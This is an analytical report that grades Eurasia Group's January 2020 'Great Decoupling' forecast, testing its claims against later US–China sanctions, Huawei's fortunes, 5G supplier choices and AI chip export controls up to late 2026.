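# Eurasia Group's 2020 forecast "The Great Decoupling" and how it has held up

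## What the forecast said and how it can be checked

Eurasia Group is a political-risk consultancy based in New York that advises companies and investors on how politics may affect their business. Ian Bremmer founded it in 1998 and is its president. Every January, Bremmer and the firm's chairman, Cliff Kupchan, publish a ranked list of ten Top Risks, which Eurasia Group's *Top Risks for 2019* (2019) introduced as the political risks "most likely to play out over the course of the year". They also name a few "red herrings", which Eurasia Group (2020) defined as issues that get media attention but are unlikely to cause much trouble that year. Bremmer, quoted in AlterNet (2026), said of a later list that the firm ranks risks by impact, likelihood and imminence, so second place does not mean second most probable.

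On 6 January 2020, Eurasia Group ranked "The Great Decoupling" second on its list of top risks for the year. Decoupling here means the United States and China reducing or cutting their economic and technological ties. Bremmer and Kupchan expected the split, which had begun in a few strategic technologies, to spread through both economies and be hard to undo.

The United States and China had been in a trade war since 2018. Washington had based its tariffs on an investigation under Section 301, a provision of US trade law that lets the government retaliate against foreign practices it judges unfair. The September 2018 tariff list alone covered 5,745 Chinese products, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2019). Washington's other main tool was export controls, which forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. In May 2019 the US Commerce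 Department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms networks, to its Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled technology only under such a licence.

The tariff dispute had calmed by January 2020. When the forecast came out, the two governments were nine days from signing a limited trade agreement, the Phase One deal. In the full Top Risks report, Bremmer and Kupchan (2020) described a trade war "fought to a standstill", with a truce in place and little chance of a breakthrough. They forecast a wider separation while many investors were hoping for lower tariffs, which counts somewhat in their favour.

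### Two earlier versions

The firm had raised the idea before. Its third risk for 2018 was a "Global tech cold war", with AI at the centre. Bremmer and Kupchan (2018), in *Risk 3*, described a race between US and Chinese companies to master AI and supercomputing, whose winner might dominate the coming decades. They thought the race was close, because the United States had the best talent but China was training many more technologists. They also expected a struggle for customers in Africa, India, Brazil and even Europe, which would have to decide whose products and standards to adopt for civilian infrastructure, consumer goods and government security equipment. They did not use the word "decoupling", but they saw the internet breaking into separate spheres as China, Russia and others put up barriers to data and tried to rely less on Western hardware and software.

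Decoupling does appear a year later, in the sixth risk for 2019, "Innovation winter". This was a politically driven fall in the money and talent available for new technologies. Bremmer and Kupchan (2019) wrote in *Risk 6* that tariffs were already pushing US firms to move parts of their supply chains out of China, and that "the decoupling will accelerate". They expected US visa limits to cut the flow of Chinese science and engineering students and workers, and Washington and like-minded governments to try to keep Chinese suppliers out of 5G mobile networks. They also expected Beijing to require countries that received major investment under its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to use Chinese 5G equipment. The second risk on the same list was the US–China relationship. Eurasia Group thought something fundamental in it had broken, whatever happened to economic ties.

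By January 2020, Eurasia Group had already published many of the ideas in the forecast. The 2020 text added a bolder claim about how far the split would spread, a forecast of China's response, a ranking of the regions that would lean toward China, and the suggestion that the divide might be permanent.

### The text of January 2020

AI, prominent in 2018, is almost absent from the 2020 forecast. The prose names semiconductors, cloud computing and 5G as the strategic sectors at the heart of the dispute, and AI appears only in a chart in the full report. The first half of that chart lists drivers of decoupling, including the Section 301 investigation and a group of technologies (AI, quantum computing, 5G, supercomputing and semiconductors). Some press coverage reversed cause and effect. *Trump, Brexit, climate change politics among the biggest global risks in 2020* (2020), an article in the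 South African newspaper The Citizen, presented sharper competition in AI and the other fields as a result of decoupling, while the chart presents it as a cause. Bremmer and Kupchan made no prediction about AI models or the processors that run them, so they can be credited for what later happened to AI chips only through their more general claims about semiconductors and export controls.

They did not number their claims. For grading, the text of Bremmer and Kupchan (2020), in *Risk 2*, divides fairly naturally into five:

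- Claim A: The United States and China go on "designing out" each other's technology, which means replacing the other country's components or software in their own products. China's response surprises markets more than US controls do.
- Claim B: During 2020 the separation spreads from the strategic technologies into wider trade, investment, media and academic research.
- Claim C: Other countries take sides. South Korea tilts toward China, and the shift toward China is strongest in Southeast Asia, followed by sub-Saharan Africa, eastern Europe and Latin America.
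- Claim D: Both governments use trade and supply chains as weapons, and supply chains become more regional and less global.
- Claim E: The divide is hard to reverse.

This list omits two of the text's most striking statements: that the decision to decouple was the most important development for globalisation since the collapse of the Soviet Union, and that Beijing had concluded decoupling was inevitable. A grader would have little to measure in either, because the first is a judgement of importance and the second is a report of what Chinese leaders believed.

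Huawei had already said it was making 5G base stations without US-sourced technology, and Claim A begins with Bremmer and Kupchan's prediction that this process would "continue". They also expected Huawei and other Chinese companies to build alternatives that would reduce the US lead in mobile operating systems and business software. Market share data can be used to check this prediction. It is much harder to check their argument that investors were prepared for tougher US controls but not for a dramatic increase in Chinese support for home-grown innovation. Their two examples of that support were a new $29 billion national semiconductor fund and a plan for a second Silicon Valley in the Greater Bay Area, a region of 100 million people in southern China that includes Hong Kong. Both were public knowledge when they wrote, so any surprise would have to come from how large the effort became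 or how well it worked. They proposed no measure of what markets expected.

The wording of claim B varies between versions. In the report, the split moves into "a broader array of economic activity", and the press release explicitly ties this to 2020. GZERO Media's *Top Risks 2020* (2020), a summary by the firm's media subsidiary, describes a move into "broader trade and investment". This version is the easiest to test, because governments publish statistics on both. The second half of the chart in the full report also helps, as it lists consequences that include restructured supply chains, separate research and development, US action against Chinese researchers and students, falling investment, scrutiny of Chinese companies listed on US stock markets, and a growing risk of separate internets. Tariffs on thousands of ordinary products were in force long before January 2020, so the dispute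 had already spread beyond advanced technology, and claim B is a forecast only if it means more than that.

Claim C contains the most precise sentence in the text, a ranking of four regions. There are 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would have about a 4% chance of being right, and a correct one would be real evidence of insight. Purchases are a better test of a shift toward China than votes at the United Nations or the tone of a summit, because Bremmer and Kupchan wrote of a contest over who would supply consumers with smartphones, networks, mobile payments, e-commerce and financial services. Their argument about South Korea was also commercial. Chinese companies such as Huawei needed advanced chips that did not come from the United States, which made Taiwan more important to Beijing and would, "for the same reason", draw South Korea closer.

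The half of claim D about trade being used as a weapon describes the past. Its examples, the US export ban on Huawei and China's blocking of Canadian canola, are both from 2019. The third risk on the 2020 list, on US–China relations, is more forward-looking. Bremmer and Kupchan expected sanctions, export controls and boycotts "with shorter fuses" and more openly political aims. The other half of claim D, about regional supply chains, has no date or measure. It is also easy to confuse with the simpler claim that production leaves China. If a US company moves a factory from China to Vietnam, production has left China, but the supply chain is no more regional because the goods still cross the Pacific. Moving the factory to Mexico would make it more regional.

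"The Great Decoupling" states claim E at two strengths. It says in the body that decoupling creates a "hard-to-reverse" divide, and in the last line that the rifts "risk becoming permanent". Only the first version is worth grading. The second can never fail, since a risk that did not come about may still have been a risk.

### Choices for a grader

The list is a forecast for one year, but nobody can tell within a year whether a divide is lasting. Each claim therefore needs two verdicts, one for the end of 2020 (the 2020 horizon) and one for late 2026 (the long horizon). The two can differ, as an earlier forecast shows. In February 2019 the firm published a forecast, made with Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs a network of unusually accurate forecasters, of whether US tariffs on most of those 5,745 products would be higher, lower or the same on 2 March. The forecasters first put the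 chance of an increase at 28.9%, then cut it to 3.4% and gave 95.5% to no change. The tariffs were unchanged on 2 March, but Washington raised them from 10% to 25% on 10 May, so the same forecast would have been badly wrong if the deadline had been ten weeks later.

That question had a date, a list of products, three possible outcomes and a probability for each. The Great Decoupling has none of these, although the firm knew how to supply them. Eurasia Group's *Superforecast on Top Risk #2* (2019) announced a partnership with Good Judgment to publish probabilities on that year's Top Risks. The 2020 text instead relies on the word "will". This is normal in the field. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) observed that scholars, practitioners and pundits often prefer to leave their uncertainty vague. If a unique event such as the separation of two superpowers could have no meaningful probability,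 the same would be true of most events in political forecasting, including those for which Eurasia Group offered probabilities in 2019. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this doubt about unique events to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, and contrast it with the view that every event is unique in some way, depending on what one compares it with.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Bremmer and Kupchan had held each claim at 80%. They gave no such number. The standard way to score it is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where what happened counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not:

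Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A claim held at 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the grader judges it true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as much, if the grader judges it false. The wording is so loose that the verdict can depend entirely on the choice of measure. On claim B, a grader who counts new government restrictions on investment and research may reach one verdict, and a grader who looks at the value of goods crossing the Pacific may reach the opposite one, even if they agree on all the facts.

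Averaging over five claims does not remove the effect. If four are true and one is false, the average score is 0.16, comfortably better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Changing one more verdict from true to false raises the average to 0.28, so a single judgement call can move a forecaster from better than that baseline to worse. The measure for each claim therefore has to follow from the forecast's wording in January 2020, and where two measures fit that wording equally well, the verdict should include both results.

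The right test of the forecast is a comparison with simple extrapolation, because a forecaster can be right every year by predicting that current trends will continue. Critics have accused Bremmer of doing this before. The New Republic quoted the writer Aaron Timms, who said that Bremmer's only good predictions were those "with a 100 percent probability of success", though that is a jibe and not a measurement.

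*Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a model for checking a forecast like this one. Its researchers break a scenario into near-term signs, attach one or more measurable quantities to each, and ask a crowd to forecast those quantities. They then compare the crowd's answers with a projection from past data to see how far the two differ.

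On claim A, someone who extended the trend of 2019 might have given a 95% chance that the two countries would go on designing out each other's technology. If that came true, the extrapolator would score 0.0025, better than the 0.04 of the imaginary forecaster at 80%. Being right on this claim would therefore not show that Bremmer and Kupchan had done better than extrapolation. The same goes for the use of trade as a weapon, and for production leaving China, which they had reported as a fact a year earlier. Most of the weight belongs on the parts of their text that departed from the trend, because there it could beat the extrapolator. Those parts are the surprise in markets, the spread into new parts of the economy, South Korea, the order of the regions, and the difficulty of going back.

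### The pandemic update and the firm's own review

Bremmer and Kupchan (2020) revised the whole *Top Risks 2020* list for the coronavirus on 19 March, ten weeks after publication. They kept the Great Decoupling in second place and said the pandemic was accelerating it. Decoupling had been "marching ahead" before the outbreak, they wrote, and had spread from technology to finance and scientific cooperation. The virus was now extending it to manufacturing and services, as companies switched suppliers, closed facilities and moved staff. Companies would have to choose between leaving China for good and staying with costly backups. Bremmer and Kupchan expected the broader separation to become "more, not less, deeply entrenched". Under the risk on US–China relations, they added that a second trade deal was nearly impossible and that rising tensions could unravel the first.

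The update makes the 2020 horizon harder to grade. Travel between the two countries stopped for public health reasons, so cancelled flights that year are not enough to show decoupling. Evidence for claim B should come from political decisions or from changes that outlasted the emergency. The update is also a new forecast, made with more information, so it should not count for or against the January text. It gives no figures to support its statement that decoupling had spread into finance and science before the outbreak. If that statement is right, part of claim B came true within weeks or was already true when it was made.

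GZERO Media (2020) reviewed the list on 17 December 2020. The writer disclosed that Bremmer was their boss and that they had worked on the Top Risks reports for 16 years. They treated the second and third risks as a single argument that technological decoupling would lead to a more open clash over security, influence and values. They observed that these processes were well under way before January, but that the pandemic had given leaders in both countries new reasons to blame each other and had encouraged Xi Jinping, China's president, to be more aggressive over Hong Kong. They identified the eighth risk, on Iran, Iraq and Syria, as the report's major miss, if it had one.

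The writer assessed whether relations between the two governments had worsened, which was more the subject of the third risk than the second. The review doesn't cover whether decoupling had spread beyond technology, which countries had moved toward China, or supply chains, and it contains no trade or investment figures. The writer also didn't consider how much credit to give a forecast for a trend already well under way. The writer ended the 2020 review by encouraging readers to return to the full report and decide for themselves where Bremmer and Kupchan had been right and wrong. Later reviews are more systematic. For example, GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* gives a separate argument and verdict for each risk.

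## Huawei, 5G and the countries in between

Huawei is the only company that Bremmer and Kupchan name in the forecast. Their claim A depends on whether Huawei could do without American technology, and claim C depends on which countries would keep buying from it. In January 2020 Huawei had been on the Entity List for nearly eight months, and its sales were still growing. The sanctions that seriously hurt it came later that year, when the Commerce Department changed the rules twice.

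### How the sanctions worked

On 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States to its Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited an indictment that accused Huawei of supplying Iran with US goods, technology and banking services without a licence. From then on, anyone sending Huawei an item "subject to" US export regulations needed a licence, and officials would refuse applications by default.

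Much of what Huawei bought was not subject to those regulations. *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a product made abroad was exempt if controlled US content made up less than 25% of it and it fell outside the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some foreign goods made with US technology. A chip made in Taiwan on American machines can have almost no US content, because the machines are not part of the chip. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, could therefore design processors with American software and have Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) make them without breaking any US rule.

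On 15 May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce moved to restrict this arrangement. Its *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* said Huawei was getting round the listing by having chips made in overseas factories with US equipment. The new rule, printed in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), required a licence for a foreign-made chip if Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced the design, the factory used essential equipment derived from certain US technology, and the seller knew the chip was going to Huawei. Testing machines counted as essential equipment. Chips already in production on 15 May could still go to Huawei until 14 September.

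TSMC could hardly avoid this. According to Counterpoint Research, the three largest American toolmakers alone held more than 40% of the chip equipment market in 2019. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reported that TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and announced that it would end shipments in mid-September.

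The May rule applied only to chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy standard processors designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended that on 17 August. It covered chips "no matter from whose design" if Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or if the chip would go into something Huawei made. An industry association asked for an exemption for technology several generations old. The bureau refused, but agreed to consider licences case by case for items that could support only 4G or older networks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) described the aim as restricting foreign-made chips "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips".

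### What happened to Huawei

Huawei's revenue grew in 2020, when it could draw on stockpiled chips, and then fell sharply. The table uses Huawei's own figures up to 2023, its chairman's figure for 2024 as reported by Fortune (2025), and Huawei's (2026) published results for 2025.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% |
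| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | +0.9% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | +9.6% |
| 2024 | about 860 | +22% |
| 2025 | 880.9 | +2.2% |

Phones account for most of the fall. Revenue in the consumer business dropped by nearly half in 2021, to 243.4 billion yuan, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021*. Part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, which had been shipping more than 70 million phones a year. Huawei sold it in November 2020 to a group of dealers and a state-backed company in Shenzhen. Honor was not on the Entity List once it left Huawei, and within months it was buying processors from the American company Qualcomm. So although the sanctions pushed Huawei away from US suppliers, they also led a large part of its old business to buy from those suppliers again.

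Huawei returned to high-end phones in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the phone's main chip using a 7-nanometre process. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space. TSMC had made Huawei's 2020 flagship chip at 5 nanometres, so the Chinese replacement was a generation behind a chip from three years earlier. It was still more advanced than many people in Washington had thought possible under the sanctions. In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei.

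In the third quarter of 2026 Huawei was the largest phone seller in China, with 12.2 million phones and about 21% of the market, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026). But that market is shrinking, and in 2019 Huawei shipped about 240 million phones worldwide, including Honor phones. The recovery is also getting more expensive. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) reports that revenue rose 9.6% in the first half of 2026 but profit fell 36%, mainly because components cost more and Huawei spent about 26% of its revenue on research.

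This is mixed evidence for claim A's prediction about markets. Morrison Foerster wrote that companies in Huawei's supply chain had been expecting tougher rules since early 2020, which fits Bremmer and Kupchan's view that investors were braced for US controls. But Bremmer and Kupchan also expected a bigger shock from China's response, and at the end of 2020 Huawei was selling a phone brand because it could not get chips. Judging by Huawei, that prediction was wrong for 2020 but, given the Mate 60, had partly come true by late 2026.

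### Base stations and software

Teardowns of Huawei's base stations are one way to test the prediction that the company would build them without US technology. In October 2020 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a teardown by Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo company, in which American parts made up about 27% of the estimated component cost. In a second teardown, published in early 2023, the share was about 1%, though the station was a smaller type.

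A base station with no American components can still contain chips that TSMC or SMIC made on American machines. The 2020 rules exploited this dependence, which a count of parts does not capture. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, correctly said in May 2020 that Huawei's effort to replace US suppliers was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". The prediction had therefore partly come true in 2020. By late 2026 it has come true for components but is unproven for the equipment that makes them.

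The United States was also moving to remove Huawei equipment from its networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in August 2020 that Congress had authorised $1 billion to help rural operators replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, its smaller Chinese rival. Some commenters on the rule estimated that as many as a quarter of US rural carriers had Huawei equipment. The general claim that both countries would keep removing each other's technology was a safe one in January 2020, and it has held up over both time horizons.

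Bremmer and Kupchan took more of a risk in predicting that Chinese companies would build rival software ecosystems and reduce the US lead. Huawei had announced its operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, but didn't launch it on phones until June 2021. Fierce Network reported more than 220 million Huawei devices using it that year. This figure overstates how separate the system was, because early versions could run Android apps. HarmonyOS 5, released in 2024, can't run them. At the end of 2025, HarmonyOS 5 and its successor ran on more than 36 million devices, and Huawei's store had over 350,000 apps and services, according to TechNode (2026).

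Huawei's phones in China come with HarmonyOS, so their market share is a fair guide to the system's share of new phones there: about 23% in the second quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third, ahead of Apple's 17.8%. Few phones outside China use it. In early 2024, Counterpoint estimated that HarmonyOS ran on about 4% of phones sold worldwide, nearly all of them in China, and Huawei was selling its phones abroad with software built on open-source Android. In business software, Huawei said in 2023 that it had replaced the American system it used to run its finances and operations with one it had written itself. The forecast was partly borne out in 2020, when the work was under way but phone users did not yet have the product. It is borne out by late 2026, since a fifth of new phones in China is enough to meet the modest standard of "chipping away".

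### Taiwan and South Korea

Bremmer and Kupchan had expected Taiwan to matter more to Beijing because its chips were not American. The May 2020 rule undid this reasoning within five months by bringing Taiwanese chips made for Huawei under US control. TSMC announced plans for a factory in the United States the day before the rule came out, according to TechCentral's *TSMC stops new Huawei orders after US restrictions* (2020).

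Taiwanese chips did remain valuable to Huawei. In October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, a Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Fortune (2024). TSMC halted shipments to that customer and informed the US and Taiwanese authorities. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list, among 601 additions taken mainly from the lists of the United Nations and friendly countries, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The forecast offers no measure of Taiwan's "strategic importance" to Beijing, so whether it grew can't be tested. The reason given for expecting growth was wrong over both time horizons.

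The prediction that South Korea would tilt toward China failed in the same way. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory chip makers, also depend on American equipment, and both stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. China took about a quarter of South Korea's exports that year, slightly more than in 2019, but China's share fell below a fifth in 2023 and stayed there in 2024. In December 2023, South Korea exported more to the United States than to China for the first time in two decades. Investment also shifted toward the United States. Samsung announced a $17 billion chip factory in Texas in 2021, and SK Hynix announced a $3.9 billion plant in Indiana in 2024.

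The two companies still run major factories in China, but they need US permission to bring in American equipment under the wider chip controls of October 2022. Washington first gave a one-year exemption, made it open-ended in 2023, withdrew it in 2025 and then approved supplies for 2026 alone. A country whose companies need Washington's approval each year to equip their Chinese factories has not tilted toward Beijing. The prediction was wrong over both time periods, and the small rise in China's export share in 2020 is poor evidence for the prediction because China's economy reopened from the pandemic before most others.

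### The four regions

The American rules shaped other countries' choices, including Britain's. On 28 January 2020, three weeks after the forecast, the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July, after security officials concluded that the May rule would force Huawei to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar chips whose safety they could not vouch for. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and must remove it by the end of 2027.

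The European Union moved more slowly. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020, but by June 2023 only ten of the 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude risky suppliers. In 2024 Germany agreed with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making removal compulsory across the union.

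None of this contradicts the ranking, which left out western Europe. But the ranking fits eastern Europe poorly. Bremmer and Kupchan placed the region third, ahead of Latin America, yet Poland, Romania and Estonia had already signed declarations with Washington on 5G security in 2019, and Latvia, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria followed in 2020. Hungary and Serbia were exceptions and stayed open to Huawei. In Latin America, Brazil let its operators use Huawei in their 5G networks after an auction in 2021, and most of its neighbours imposed no ban, although Costa Rica shut Chinese suppliers out in 2023.

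Sub-Saharan Africa, second on the list, has stayed closest to Chinese suppliers. Huawei and ZTE built most of its 4G networks, and few governments there have restricted them. But the region already relied heavily on these companies before the forecast, so this doesn't show the shift the forecast predicted.

Southeast Asia was expected to shift most, and it has bought from both European and Chinese suppliers. In 2020 Singapore's main operators chose Ericsson and Nokia for their 5G networks, and in 2021 Malaysia picked Ericsson for a single national network. Malaysia later allowed a second network, whose operator chose Huawei and ZTE. Regional opinion has also fluctuated. Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and business people across the region which power their countries should side with if forced to choose. The share choosing China was 46.4% in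 the survey published in January 2020, 38.5% a year later, 50.5% in 2024 and 47.7% in 2025.

Huawei's sales by region don't show whether the forecast ranked the regions correctly. In 2021 they fell by 16.7% in Asia-Pacific, 26.3% in the Americas and 27% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, according to Converge Digest. The smaller fall in Asia-Pacific fits the forecast, but these regions are too broad to test the ranking, and sales also fell by 31% in China, where no government was turning Huawei away. The ranking can't be tested at the 2020 horizon, because most of these countries had yet to build 5G networks. By late 2026 its exact order is wrong, because eastern Europe belongs last. The looser claim that countries would take sides was partly right at both horizons, because many US allies did, while much of Southeast Asia and Latin America bought from both sides.

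### Two readings of the recovery

One reading of Huawei's recovery is that US sanctions sped up the separation Eurasia Group foresaw by creating a protected customer for China's chip industry. While Huawei could order the world's best chips from TSMC, it had little reason to buy worse ones from SMIC. After September 2020 it could no longer order from TSMC, and its money and engineers went to Chinese suppliers. Huawei told Yicai Global that it had designed and mass-produced 381 chip models in six years.

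The other reading is that Huawei was already building rival technology and the sanctions delayed it. Its chip unit, HiSilicon, dates from 2004, and in May 2019 HiSilicon's president told staff that the company had spent years preparing backup chips in case it lost access to American ones. Huawei had also announced HarmonyOS before the forecast. Ross described an existing "indigenization effort" when he announced the restrictions that cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei's revenue in 2025 was still about 1% below its 2020 peak. An industry observer told Yicai Global that clever chip design cannot replace breakthroughs in hardware.

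The readings disagree about what would have happened if TSMC had remained Huawei's supplier, which nobody can observe. The backup plan offers some evidence, because the backups were chip designs and Huawei still relied on TSMC to make its most advanced ones. So the sanctions probably made Huawei move to Chinese factories sooner and set back the quality of its chips by several years. Bremmer and Kupchan predicted separation, not Chinese success, so both effects are compatible with claim A. The delay counts only against the part of the claim that expected China's response to be the bigger surprise.

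## Chip export controls and the AI supply chain

The 2020 rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC applied to one company and its affiliates. The Commerce Department's rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China and restricted sales of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Claim A depends on whether Chinese companies then replaced American chips with their own. Claim E depends on whether the two governments could restore the trade once one of them wanted it back, as Washington partly did from the summer of 2025.

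### The rule of October 2022

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The rule required sellers to get a licence before sending China any chip above certain technical limits, or any computer containing one, and officials would refuse most applications. A new version of the foreign direct product rule applied the same limits to foreign-made chips.

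The rule also required licences for certain advanced chipmaking machines. Any other item under US export regulations needed a licence if the seller knew it would help a Chinese plant make advanced chips. Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* put the cut-off for advanced chips at manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below. "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, needed a licence to support such plants even with goods that US regulations did not otherwise cover. For example, an American engineer could not service a Dutch machine in one of these plants without a licence.

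The 2022 rule restricted chips by product and country rather than by buyer, so a Chinese internet company with no known military ties faced the same limits as a weapons laboratory. A forecaster in January 2020 could not have predicted this simply by extending the existing trend.

### How Nvidia designed around the limits

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, had a product that narrowly met both.

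According to Nvidia's data sheet, the A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is:

624 × 8 = 4,992

The data sheet also lists a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the rule does not count it. The A100 exceeded the performance threshold by 4%, and its interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second exactly met the other threshold, so it needed a licence.

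Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800 to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips for China had slower interconnects but the same peak performance, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), and the A800's interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600, which is presumably why an Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in The Express Tribune, stressed that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit.

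Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. But US officials concluded that the modified chips were nearly as good for training. In October 2023 they dropped the interconnect test, as CSET describes. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The A800 met both tests, with a score of 4,992 and a performance density of about 6.0 (4,992 ÷ 826). The new limits were due to take effect in mid-November, but the US government applied them to Nvidia's chips on 23 October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

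The Bureau of Industry and Security said the density test was "designed to preempt future workarounds". Nvidia then produced the H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Both were just below the thresholds for a lighter licensing tier, which started at a score of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for slower chips.

| Chip | Performance score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | Licence needed under 2022 limits? | Under 2023 limits? |
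|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

None of this looks like designing out. Nvidia was redesigning its products to stay in China, and Chinese companies were buying them.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 after all, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and commitments. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

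By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September the regulator told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for their market.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales revenue. The H200's performance score is nearly seven times that of the H20, which his administration had blocked eight months earlier. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its share as a tariff.

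In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that Washington had licensed more Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible. In August, Beijing began to approve imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s. Each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

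At the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). Jensen Huang, who had championed the sales, had left as chief executive the week before and returned six days later.

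On 3 December Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as Huang's first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of such smuggling. Senators also wanted to know how many chips had gone missing, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* discusses. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a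 middle estimate of 140,000.

The H200 episode tests claim E almost directly. Washington lifted a barrier and offered China a much better chip, yet the first deliveries took eight months and sales lasted about one quarter. The trade required both governments to relax their restrictions at the same time, and neither trusted the other enough to keep it open. A skeptic could argue that the obstacle was still a policy either government could change, since $2.4 billion of trade appeared within weeks of Beijing relaxing its own restrictions. As of late 2026, claim E has held up well for AI chips. It was untested at the end of 2020, when Nvidia could still sell its best chips to most Chinese customers.

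### Nvidia's losses and Huawei's gains

Nvidia's business in China took a long time to shrink. When Washington first restricted the A100 chip in August 2022, Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk, according to Fortune (2023). Its annual reports, which count customers by billing address, show Chinese revenue of $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022, $5.8 billion the next year, $10.3 billion the year after and $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. Over the same period, China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved from 26% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew faster. For more than two years after the October 2022 rule, the falling share therefore suggested decoupling, while the rising dollar sales suggested the opposite.

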